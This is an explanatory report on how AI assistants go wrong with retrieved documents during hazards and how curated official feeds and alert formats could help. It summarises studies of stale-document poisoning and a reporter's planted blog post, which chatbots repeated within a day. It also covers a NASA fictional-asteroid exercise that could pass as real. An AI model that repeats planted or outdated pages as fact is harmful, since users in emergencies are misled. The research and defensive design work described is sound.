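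The opposite error is to accept a false or outdated document. A model with a 2026 cutoff may have learned that the asteroid will miss, but still give a 3.1% chance of impact if a search returns an old article. Grok may have made this kind of error in July 2025, when it told users that the tsunami alerts were over.

Fixing one error can make the other worse. An assistant that always followed the retrieved document would never ignore a correct one, but it would repeat every false one.

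### Early tests

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a test of 600 questions, some with answers that change within a year, such as Brad Pitt's latest film. In April 2023 the researchers put the questions to models without web access. GPT-4 generally did best on the fast-changing questions, but it never got more than 15% right and declined to answer 60%. When the researchers added Google search results to the prompt in date order, GPT-4's accuracy on the whole test rose by 32.6 percentage points, or by 49 points under a stricter standard that required every statement in the answer to be correct.

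The researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, because they had to keep the answer key up to date. That rule excludes questions about tsunami alerts, new earthquakes and the impact probability of an asteroid that astronomers are still tracking.

FreshQA showed that search helps, but it did not show what happens when the retrieved document is wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. They asked each question once without a document and once with a document in which they had often altered the answer.

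| Model | Accepted a false document when its own answer was right | Kept its own false answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

All six models accepted false documents far more often than they ignored correct ones. They were less likely to accept figures that were further from their own answers. GPT-4o, for example, put the maximum daily dose of one antipsychotic at 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

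Distrusting surprising numbers protects users from absurd errors, but an estimate of a hazard can change greatly and still be correct. Wu and colleagues changed doses and records by at most a factor of ten. NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell from 3.1% to 0.004% in six days, a factor of 775, so a model with this tendency might reject the correct figure.

### Ignoring a correct page

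Web search is now standard in AI assistants, but they don't always read what they find. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including drug labels, company finances and footballers' clubs. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its normal web search. They then gave the same fixed set of search results to Luna and to six configurations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

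With the fixed results, the models answered 86% to 95% of plain questions correctly. Many of the outdated answers came from snippets, the few lines of text a search engine shows with each link. In August 2026, for example, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna cited the company's website after running one search and opening none of the 18 results.

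Luna relied on snippets alone in 54% of its normal searches. In the test with fixed results, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% when it opened one and cited it. This doesn't prove that opening a page prevents errors, because models may open pages more often for questions they would have got right anyway.

The researchers got better evidence from a further test, in which they asked models to check about 50 outdated claims about sports. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the researchers put that page in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, endorsements fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8b, a smaller model, improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

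Walters and colleagues examined how a model can fail even with the right page in its prompt. They measured how strongly each layer of the model's calculations favoured a footballer's old and new clubs. When Qwen3-8b failed, the upper layers favoured the new club at first, but the last few favoured the old one. The model had evidently processed the new information without using it in the answer. The prompt also contained a false line naming the old club, so training may not have been the only influence.

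When the researchers asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers contradicted those answers.

### Accepting an outdated page

An outdated official page can be harder to reject than a forgery, because it is genuine and was once correct. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests models on 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. It counts a failure only if a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after reading one outdated document.

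With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers after reading an outdated document, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. A developer who simply tells a model to follow the official page could therefore double the harm from an outdated page.

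The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, but the newer GPT-5.5 was also vulnerable, abandoning 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

For 50 of the changes, the researchers showed models the same old document and varied only the current date, so that the advice was still valid in one version and obsolete in the other. The models mostly failed to adjust their answers to the date. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

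A publication date doesn't show how long a statement stays true. On the afternoon of the July 2025 tsunami, a model given the 3:51 p.m. message for Hawaii and the current time would have had to work out whether the message still applied. Software could have added a note to the message, such as "A newer message replaced this one at 5:10 p.m."

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They dated each passage and told the models to prefer the newest information. An outdated passage cut performance by at least 20% even when the search had also returned the current one. When the search returned only outdated passages, the models tended to answer confidently and wrongly, but with no relevant passages at all, they more often admitted that they didn't know.

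The publisher's identity also affects which document a model follows. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory records about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed the records to invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This preference helps if the agency is right, but it would also favour the CDC's misleading page on vaccines and autism.

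Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. This is a risk during an emergency, when the official update may appear on one page while dozens of news sites still carry the previous figure. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% with additional training. Removing duplicate reports from the search results before the model reads them should also help.

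### Satellite images and remembered disasters

Training can override the evidence in front of a model even when no document is misleading. A team led from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, showed this with satellite images in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, November 2026). They asked 27 models whether images from 43 disasters showed buildings damaged or destroyed by a disaster. The images for each disaster showed the same area before the event, with every building intact, and afterwards.

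The researchers kept the image and question the same and added one sentence naming either the real location or a control place with no well-known disaster. The sentence never mentioned a disaster.

| Place named | Damage reported in images of intact buildings | Damage reported in images of damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The real location | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

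False reports rose to 21.6% when the question gave the date of the disaster as well as the real location. In one example, a model correctly reported no damage in a picture of the port of Beirut taken before the 2020 explosion, but reported damage when the question named the port.

Naming the real location raised false reports more than correct ones. If one site in ten were damaged, about 51% of damage reports would be correct without a place name (6.85 ÷ 13.51), but 39% would be correct with the real location (7.27 ÷ 18.61). Naming a control place would make damage reports more reliable, but the models would miss almost half of the damaged sites.

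When shown a plain grey image, the models reported damage 9.2% of the time if the researchers named the place and date of a disaster, and 0.8% of the time if they did not. The models could not have seen the damage they reported, although it is reasonable to expect damage at a place that has just had a disaster.

Several results point to training as the cause. The effect was larger for disasters that the open-weight models knew more about. It disappeared for recent disasters they didn't recognise, where the rate of false reports was 3.6% with the place and date and 5.9% without them. When the researchers attached the places and dates of famous disasters to those same images, the rate rose to 23.7%. Tests inside ten open-weight models showed that they still held the information needed to tell damaged areas from intact ones, but the place name affected how they used it.

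Naming the place led to a larger increase in false reports when the models had more visual evidence. It raised false reports by 5.6 percentage points when they saw only an image of an intact area taken after the disaster, and by 16.9 points when they could compare that image with one from before.

The error also affected simulated rescue decisions. Models had to send one search-and-rescue team to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster's place name and the damaged site had a control name than when the names were swapped.

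Chen and colleagues tried several safeguards against the effect of naming both place and date. Without them, the effect was 14.5 percentage points in these tests. Telling models to rely only on the image cut it to 3.3 points but also lowered detection of real damage by 21.3 points. A majority vote across the 27 models reduced it only to 12.3 points, because many of them made the same mistake.

The safeguard most relevant to official sources was stating the true share of damaged buildings in the prompt, which works somewhat like an official report. An effect of 6.6 points remained even with this safeguard, so some models evidently reported damage after the prompt had given them the correct answer.

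The researchers tested models on images, not official bulletins. A bulletin states the alert level in words, so a model might follow it more reliably than it interprets a satellite image. But an assistant could make a similar mistake with text. Its training on the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake might lead it to exaggerate the danger of a minor tremor there, and it might underrate an equally strong tremor in a town with no famous earthquake.

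### Open web search or curated documents

Without retrieval, a model's accuracy depends partly on its training cutoff. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested models on 363 questions about changes to American COVID-19 treatment guidelines between August 2021 and June 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before the newer guidelines, did significantly worse than later models, which scored over 90%. The older models were also weaker in other ways, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy was gradually lower for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cutoff, probably because training data contains less text about recent guidelines.

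Search can fill these gaps if it finds the right document. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and gave each of the six ratings equal weight. Standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 using their training alone.

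Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited a page. When the researchers then gave the models summaries from a curated collection of PolitiFact articles, the score of GPT-4o with search rose by another 0.16, and scores across all the models rose by 233% on average.

The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models mostly had to find the right summary and copy the answer. The study is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, but the task resembles an assistant reading an alert level from an official feed. The results show that models can usually report an answer when software gives them the right document. However, most of the claims were old, and the researchers did not test breaking news.

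A simpler way to curate is to restrict a search to trusted websites. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) asked three models from the AI search company Perplexity 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines. Limiting the search to two official neurology sites raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic model, and from about 80% to 88% or 89% for the other two. The researchers knew in advance that those sites covered the questions, whereas an assistant would first have to identify the right site for each hazard.

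The choice of model matters even when the documents are good. *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, a TechTarget article, describes a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised medical tools on several benchmarks.

Open search is often enough to find a settled fact that many reliable pages repeat. It works poorly for the current status of a tsunami warning, because only the newest official message gives it and most other pages describe an earlier stage.

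### Audits of false claims in the news

Chatbots also face conflicting documents when false stories spread online. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, regularly asks leading chatbots about such stories. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies had meanwhile given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions, but answering more questions also gave them more chances to repeat falsehoods.

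NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% in January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims. NewsGuard chooses claims that are likely to mislead chatbots, so these rates don't show how often ordinary answers are wrong.

Researchers ran a joint test with NPR that summer for its *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had promoted. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce, as they usually are in the first minutes of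 an emergency.

The British fact-checker Full Fact tested whether chatbots improve once a correct article exists. From February 2026, its reporters questioned ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing each fact check, then asked again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months but did not report the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown.

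ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model had all accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, but they gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article. Two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. Full Fact doesn't report whether those two models had retrieved its article, so they may have ignored it or never found it.

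Google objected that the reporters had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its Gemini website debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test didn't reflect the normal ChatGPT service. These are fair reasons not to rank current products by the results, though some companies build their own assistants through the same developer channels.

### Which retrieval designs reduce each error

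| Design | Ignoring a correct document | Accepting an outdated or false document |
|---|---|---|
| Put the full page in the prompt | Large reduction in two of three models | No protection if the page is outdated |
| Tell the model to follow the document | Probably helps | Roughly doubled the error with outdated documents |
| State when the document stopped applying | Not the aim | Almost eliminated the error in two large models |
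| Rank newer documents higher | May help the model find the right page | Reduced the error by 5 to 10 percentage points when dates were accurate |
| Search only official sites | Makes the right page easier to find | Excludes unofficial falsehoods, but not old official pages |

The ranking figures come from Ahmed and colleagues, who also found that incorrect dates could push outdated documents to the top. The evidence favours combining several of these designs. Software would fetch the full official statement, check whether a newer one had replaced it, and give the model the text with a clear note of whether it still applied. Instructing the model to follow the statement would then be much safer, because the software would already have removed outdated ones.

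None of these studies tested that combination on a live hazard. Most used facts that change over months or years, and even the audits of breaking news dealt with false stories instead of official alerts. During a tsunami, the centre may issue a new message while the assistant is replying, and two agencies may contradict each other.

Even a low error rate could affect many people. In the best case in Walters and colleagues' comparison, 1.3% of answers were outdated. If 100,000 people asked whether a warning was still in force, that rate would give 1,300 of them an outdated answer. The rate for a real warning could be lower if the assistant reads directly from an official feed, or higher if it relies on news sites that have not yet been updated.

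## How to choose official sources and keep them current

An assistant that reads from official feeds needs a list of feeds and a rule for how long it can use each copy. Without a list, it searches the open web and can easily use a poor source in an answer, as two incidents in early 2026 showed.

### A planted blog post and an AI-written encyclopedia

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested how easily a false page could reach users. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain describes spending 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website. It ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat and put Germain first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. Some replies noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added "this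 is not satire", the assistants seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

Probably nobody else had ever written about the subject of the hot-dog ranking, so a search found nothing to contradict the article. A search about a tsunami would normally return the warning centre's own page alongside a false one. But there may be very few pages in the first minutes after an earthquake, and ChatGPT had already repeated a single article's claim about an invented Malibu earthquake. An assistant limited to vetted sources would have found no hot-dog ranking and could have said so.

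The Guardian tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that it cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. The citations appeared on obscure or sensitive topics, according to *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* (Rahul M, 2026). Two of the topics were the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and the British historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. A Grokipedia entry may be correct, but if it is wrong, a model that cites it can repeat another model's mistake.

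In its catalogue of AI incidents, the OECD classes the fabricated blog post as an incident because the assistants had already misled users (*ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*), but it classes the Grokipedia citations as a hazard because nobody had reported a concrete harm (*AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*). Neither case involved a natural hazard or an epidemic, so they are only indirect evidence for a curated list of official sources.

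### Seven criteria, each with an example

**Legal mandate.** USGS earthquake records include a "tsunami" field, which USGS sets to 1 for large earthquakes in oceanic regions. A 1 doesn't mean a tsunami exists or is coming. USGS says it is not responsible for tsunami warnings and links to the agency that is. An assistant that read the field as a warning would cite an official source on a matter outside that source's mandate.

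Bodies that measure a hazard themselves, or calculate from the original measurements, make better official sources because they can correct their own mistakes. A weather app that passes on alerts usually can't correct errors in them. Each USGS earthquake record lists the seismic network that supplied the magnitude, so software can trace the figure to its origin.

**Published method.** NASA JPL's *Sentry API* (2021), the manual for NASA's asteroid feed, names the method behind each impact probability. It also warns that the stated probability may well be several times too high or too low, and is sometimes off by a factor of ten or more. An assistant can pass that caveat on to someone worried about the difference between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 80,000.

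**Record of correction.** ESA's *Removed from Risk List* gives the removal date and last impact probability of every asteroid ESA has cleared. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies publishes an equivalent list, *Removed Objects*. These lists let anyone check how often a source withdraws a risk and how large the risk had seemed.

**An official source should be independent of political direction.** In November 2025, appointees rewrote the CDC's vaccine page without the agency's scientists. Some parts of a record can also be more independent than others. The US government expects USGS to use place names approved by the Board on Geographic Names, which adopted "Gulf of America" after a presidential order in 2025. An earthquake record could therefore include a politically chosen name and a magnitude that seismologists calculated, and an assistant can trust the magnitude regardless of the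 name.

The best official source can depend on the user's location. The USGS earthquake catalogue is worldwide, but while it can locate an earthquake to within about 100 metres inside a dense network of stations, it can do so only to within tens of kilometres in many parts of the world. A national agency with its own dense network may be more precise within its own country. USGS publishes the regions and periods that each contributing catalogue covers, and a list of official sources could include the same information for each source.

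A list of official sources should name a particular feed and a backup, because an agency's name alone doesn't identify which of its services software should use. USGS advises automated applications to use its real-time feeds where possible, because they perform best and are the most reliably available. USGS's *ComCat Service Interruption* (2023) announced eight hours of maintenance during which catalogue searches would return an error, while data from the past 30 days would stay online.

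### Who could keep the list

Humanitarian organisations already keep similar records. IFRC's *USGS Earthquake Catalog*, an entry in the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation's documentation of its data sources, lists the source organisation, its type ("National Government"), the data licence and the feed addresses. The World Meteorological Organization keeps a register of the authorities its members have named to issue alerts. A list for assistants would also need each source's backup, its usual revision rate and the area it covers.

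An AI company could update its own list of official sources within minutes, but it might hesitate to downgrade an agency whose government regulates it. An international body would have more legitimacy, but its member governments may protect one another's agencies. One sensible arrangement is for an international body to record who has a mandate for which place, and for each company to decide how its assistant uses those sources.

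Whoever keeps the list of official sources should publish every change to it with the date, the reason, the evidence and the person or committee responsible. The short change log in NASA's asteroid manual could serve as a model. It shows that NASA replaced the default method for finding possible impacts in July 2021, so a researcher can tell which method produced an older figure. If someone hijacked an agency's website, the keeper would have to change the list first and publish the reason afterwards, perhaps within a day.

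### A fictional asteroid on NASA's website

An assistant can't safely trust everything on a domain such as nasa.gov, though that would be simpler, because some pages describe fictional hazards. CNEOS's *The 2027 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (2026), for example, describes 2026 PDC27, a fictional asteroid about 80 metres across with a 19% chance of hitting the Earth on 10 July 2038. CNEOS created the page for an exercise at the Planetary Defense Conference, which the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) will hold in Montreal in May 2027.

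The story is realistic because experts will practise with it. In it, a real telescope in Hawaii discovers the asteroid on 28 June 2026, and the impact probability starts at about 1 in 25,000. It reaches 0.1% on 8 July, then jumps to 16% when astronomers find the asteroid in earlier images from an observatory in Chile. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2026 PDC27 on 10 July 2038* (2026) gives the 16% figure, which is outdated once IAWN's *Update on Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2026 PDC27* (2026) raises it to 19%. The update's footnotes cite a real United Nations resolution and the real 1% threshold for warnings.

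Several signs mark the asteroid as fictional:

- The title of the main page includes the word "hypothetical", and the notices carry the heading "hypothetical simulation".
- The line "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" appears repeatedly between the pages of the notices.
- The designation has three letters, PDC, which astronomers would never use for a real asteroid. A footnote at the bottom of the main page explains this.
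- On a separate orbit page, CNEOS states that the information is fictional and "only an exercise".
- The risk dashboard by the NASA Asteroid Threat Assessment Project (2026) has "HYPOTHETICAL EXERCISE" headings.

Retrieval software often cuts a long page into passages and gives the model only those that match the question. For "Will an asteroid hit the Earth in 2038?", the best match would probably be the summary table on the main page. It contains the 19%, the date, the names of three real asteroid centres and a list of countries at risk, but none of the five signs. The exercise banners in the notices are outside the paragraphs, and software that strips repeated headers and footers would delete them. The three-letter designation would survive in some passages, but it helps only if the model can apply the naming rule.

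Checking the orbit could mislead an assistant further. CNEOS loaded the fictional asteroid into HORIZONS, the system JPL uses to calculate the positions of real objects, and chose the worst-case path, which passes closest to the Earth's centre. An assistant that looked up 2026 PDC27 there to verify the 19% would find an asteroid on course for a direct hit.

An assistant could also mix up two exercises. Popular Science's *What would we do if an asteroid slammed Earth* describes an earlier one, with a 72% chance of an impact on 12 July 2038, two days after the date for 2026 PDC27. An assistant that confused the two asteroids might report that the risk had changed sharply. When NASA published its summary of the earlier exercise, it said there were no known significant impact threats for the foreseeable future.

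Comparing the 19% figure with the real risk lists would catch the error. According to NASA's manual, its feed returns "specified object not found" for an asteroid that was never on its list. In the ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026), the most notable new entry, 2026 MT1, had a total impact probability of about 1 in 120,000, which was enough to rank it among the top ten risks. A 19% chance is about 23,000 times higher.

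An assistant could also mistake USGS's scenario earthquakes, which are hypothetical, for real ones, because USGS publishes feeds of them in a format with the same fields as its records of real earthquakes. The documentation lists no separate field for marking a scenario, so the safest check is the feed's address. A list of approved sources would let in the scenario feeds if it approved the whole USGS domain instead of individual feeds.

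### The Common Alerting Protocol

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a standard format for emergency alerts that puts this kind of information in fixed fields. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) defines the format, which is also an approved International Telecommunication Union standard (OASIS, *Common Alerting Protocol v1.2*, 2010). Four of its fields are especially useful to an assistant.

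| Field | Content | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual, Exercise, System, Test or Draft | Reporting an exercise as a real emergency |
| Message type | Alert, Update, Cancel, Ack (acknowledgement) or Error | Mistaking a cancellation for a new alert |
| References | Sender, identifier and time of each earlier message concerned | Applying a cancellation to the wrong alert |
| Expires | Date, time and time zone | Giving an old message as current |

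Software can check the fields of Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) messages in order. It discards every message whose status is not "Actual", then those for other areas. For each remaining message, it looks for a later update or cancellation that refers to it. If there is none and the message has not expired, the software gives it to the model. On the night of the July 2025 tsunami, a CAP cancellation for Guam would have referred to the earlier Guam messages, so software that followed the references could not have applied it to Hawaii.

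A warning's expiry time applies to the information in the message, and the danger may last longer. An agency might fail to send a replacement because its connection is down. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) has a separate code, "AllClear", for stating that the hazard no longer poses a threat. An assistant should therefore look for a newer message when a warning expires, and never treat the expiry as a cancellation.

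CAP leaves some ambiguity. Agencies may leave out the expiry time, in which case each recipient sets its own. They may also omit the references field. OASIS's *CAP issue status as of 2015-05-22* (2015) lists a task to "clarify and standardize ways to cancel a CAP alert", so software should probably be ready for cancellations in more than one form.

The fields in a message also have to be consistent. On 6 February 2018 the National Tsunami Warning Center sent a routine test message, and phones along the US East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean showed a tsunami warning. According to CBS News' *Tsunami Warning Alert Was Sent In Error, Officials Say*, the header contained the word "TEST", but the private forecaster AccuWeather passed on warnings automatically after scanning their codes. AccuWeather (2018) replied that one code marked the message as a real warning while another suggested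 a test. Its software treated the message as real because people may have only minutes to escape a tsunami.

AccuWeather had an interest in blaming the weather service, but its choice makes sense for a phone alert, which either goes out or doesn't. An assistant can explain the conflict within the message, for example by replying, "A tsunami warning has just gone out, but part of the message says it is a test. Move away from the shore and stay away until the warning centre confirms whether the warning is real."

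### What the earthquake and asteroid feeds contain

A USGS feed shows each record's status, when the record was last updated, and when USGS generated the feed. One feed, which USGS (2026) generated on 2 August at 16:27 UTC, listed a magnitude 4.6 earthquake that had occurred in Nicaragua at 16:09. Its record had last changed at 16:25 and had the status "reviewed", so an assistant could have told a user 18 minutes after the earthquake that a person had already looked at the record.

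If software requests a deleted earthquake record by its identifier, USGS returns error code 409 unless the request asks for deleted records. Software can find revisions efficiently by requesting every record updated since its last request. It should store all of an earthquake's identifiers, because the preferred one may change and a search for the old one alone could fail.

NASA's asteroid feed gives one reply for an asteroid that has been removed from the list, including the removal date, and another for one that was never on it. The difference matters to a user because the first reply means "astronomers have ruled out the impact" and the second means "I can't find that asteroid." Both replies have status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the code would miss the difference.

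That feed also mixes time zones, giving the last observation in UTC but the time of the calculation in California time. One example in the manual has a calculation date of 4 p.m. on 31 December 1969, which is midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. Many computers count time from that moment, so the field was almost certainly blank. An assistant should treat such a date as missing.

### Working out an expiry time

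Suppose an agency revises a statement at random moments, at an average rate r, and an assistant holds a copy of age t. Divide t into n short slices. The chance of a revision in any one slice is about rt/n, so the chance of no revision in any of them is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt). The copy is out of date if at least one revision has arrived, so:

P(out of date) = 1 − e^(−rt)

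If a warning centre revises a bulletin every 30 minutes on average, a 15-minute-old copy has rt = 0.5 and is out of date 39% of the time. If an agency revises a figure once a day, a copy of the same age has rt ≈ 0.01 and is out of date 1% of the time.

A developer sets the expiry time t by choosing an acceptable chance p that a copy is out of date and solving for t, which gives t = −ln(1 − p)/r, where r is the average revision rate. For p = 5%, a copy expires after about 5% of the average interval between revisions.

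The choice of p depends on how bad an outdated answer is compared with the delay of fetching a new copy. If it is 100 times as bad, the assistant should fetch a new copy whenever the chance that its current one is out of date exceeds 1 in 100. The table uses a ratio of 100 for tsunamis and 20 for everything else. Both ratios are assumptions, as are the revision intervals for earthquakes and for asteroids out of view.

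| Statement | Average time between revisions | Acceptable chance | Expiry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami alert in force | 30 minutes | 1% | 18 seconds |
| Earthquake 10 minutes ago | 10 minutes | 5% | About 30 seconds |
| Earthquake 10 days ago | 10 days | 5% | About half a day |
| Asteroid under close watch | 1 day | 5% | 74 minutes |
| Asteroid out of view | 30 days | 5% | 37 hours |
| International outbreak count | 14 days | 5% | 17 hours |

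In practice, an 18-second limit means fetching the tsunami bulletin again for every question, including follow-up questions in the same conversation.

The earthquake rows assume that the revision rate is inversely proportional to the time since the shaking. Slides from a workshop by AI4EPS, a project on machine learning in seismology, support the general pattern. According to the slides, catalogues change often in the hours and days after a large earthquake, while a full review of an active aftershock sequence takes months to years. If the revision rate is 1/s per minute when an earthquake is s minutes old, a copy made at minute s₁ and used at minute s₂ is out of date with probability 1 − s₁/s₂. A copy made 10 minutes after the shaking has a 50% chance of being out of date 10 minutes later, while one made after 10 hours takes another 10 hours to reach 50%.

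Real revisions don't arrive entirely at random. If a centre sent a bulletin exactly every 30 minutes, a copy fetched at a random moment would be out of date after 15 minutes in 50% of cases, compared with 39% under the formula. Asteroid revisions stop when the Moon is too bright, and then several arrive in one evening. Developers should therefore adjust the rate as the state of the hazard changes, and let a newer message or the agency's expiry time override the calculation.

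An outdated copy can still be right. After its first message to Hawaii in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent 19 more messages over about 19 hours, and only three changed the alert level. At that rate, a 15-minute-old copy would have given the wrong level about 4% of the time. The other messages mattered to some users because they updated the earthquake's magnitude and the wave heights.

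A copy's age is the time since someone fetched it from the agency. If a search engine stored the page three hours ago and the assistant retrieves that copy now, the copy is three hours old.

### Rules for when a source fails, and their costs

When an official source is down, an assistant must not treat the failed request as "no alert". NASA's feed returns code 503 when it is overloaded, but returns 200 and an empty list when a search has no matches, so the software has to pass that difference on to the model. The assistant should then try the backup and tell the user which source it used, as it could have done with ESA when wildfires closed JPL in January 2025. If a tsunami centre can't be reached and no other centre has a mandate for the same coast, the assistant should give the last confirmed alert with its time, say that it could not check for a newer one, and add the standing advice to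 leave the shore after strong shaking. The drawback is that some people will stay away from home after the alert has ended.

**Withdrawn records.** When an agency withdraws a record, the assistant should stop giving it as current, report the withdrawal, and look for the reason. NASA removes an asteroid once observations have eliminated every possible impact, so removal is good news. The deletion of an earthquake is less clear until the agency explains it, as in the Nevada case. The assistant should also correct what it has already told the user, within the same conversation where possible. In one scenario in the CAP standard, officials cancel a false alarm by referring to the original message, so that phone systems still delivering it stop and broadcasters announce the cancellation. The drawback of this rule is that if staff delete a real earthquake by accident, the assistant will cast doubt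 on it until they restore the record.

**Disagreement among agencies.** Many apparent disagreements arise because the statements concern different places, times or quantities, so the assistant should check this first. If the agencies do disagree, it should follow the one responsible for the user's question. If several have equal standing, as the asteroid centres do, it should give their figures side by side. If two responsible agencies give conflicting instructions and the user may have only minutes to act, it should relay the more protective instruction and mention the conflict. In Ilwaco, that rule would have kept people on the hill until the state admitted its mistake. Frequent unnecessary precautions could also make people slower to respond.

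**A source that departs from its peers without new evidence.** If an agency reverses a settled position, cites no new data and stands apart from comparable bodies, the assistant should still report what the agency says but should weigh the statement instead of deferring to it. The change should cover only the affected subject and have a review date. For the CDC's vaccine page, a public log entry might have read:

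"On 20 November 2025, the policy for CDC statements changed from deference to weighing, but only on vaccines and autism. The agency reversed its position without new studies showing a link, and specialist bodies disagree. The change is due for review in three months."

The assistant would have kept relaying the CDC's measles counts. The CDC's April 2020 advice to wear masks differed from the WHO's but would not have triggered the rule, because the CDC cited new evidence. An agency that issues the first alert about an emergency would not trigger it either, because its peers have not had time to respond.

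This rule has the most serious drawbacks of the four. It lets whoever keeps the list overrule a public agency, and an agency that disagrees with all the others is sometimes right. The list's keepers would also face political pressure over each decision. The published log would help outsiders check whether the keepers apply the same test to agencies the keepers like.

### Whether such lists favour rich countries and established agencies

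Most of the criteria cost money to meet. The United States and Japan can provide a dense seismic network, a documented feed and servers that withstand a surge of requests more easily than a small island state can. A strict list would therefore send many users to foreign agencies that know less about the users' coast and may publish only in English.

The Maldives is an example of what joining can involve. Its meteorological service, MMS, issued a tender for a consultant to build a web-based CAP system and a mobile app. The system had to follow both the OASIS standard and Google's own specification for public alerts. Following Google's specification may bring the alerts to more people, but it also lets a private company help decide how a government's warnings reach its citizens.

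Limiting the list to bodies with a mandate also favors established agencies. It would have excluded Sam Deen and Derek Lam, who found evidence that asteroid 2024 YR4 would miss the Moon a few days before the official announcement. Admitting independent researchers would let in good work like theirs, but also people who claim to predict earthquakes, and whoever keeps the list would need specialists to tell them apart.

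The keeper can reduce the bias against poorer countries by making a legal mandate the only condition for entry. The other criteria would determine how an assistant uses a source. If a national agency has a mandate but no reliable feed, the assistant could relay its latest bulletin, say how old it is, and supplement it with a regional centre's measurements. The keeper could also publish the countries for which it has no usable source, so that donors know where a feed would help most. If an agency warns people only by radio, an assistant can do little more than name the station and give the standing safety advice.

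## Arguments for and against deference

Even with a good list of official sources, developers still have to decide whether an assistant should simply repeat what those sources publish. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Official bodies hold current, vetted measurements that an assistant lacks.
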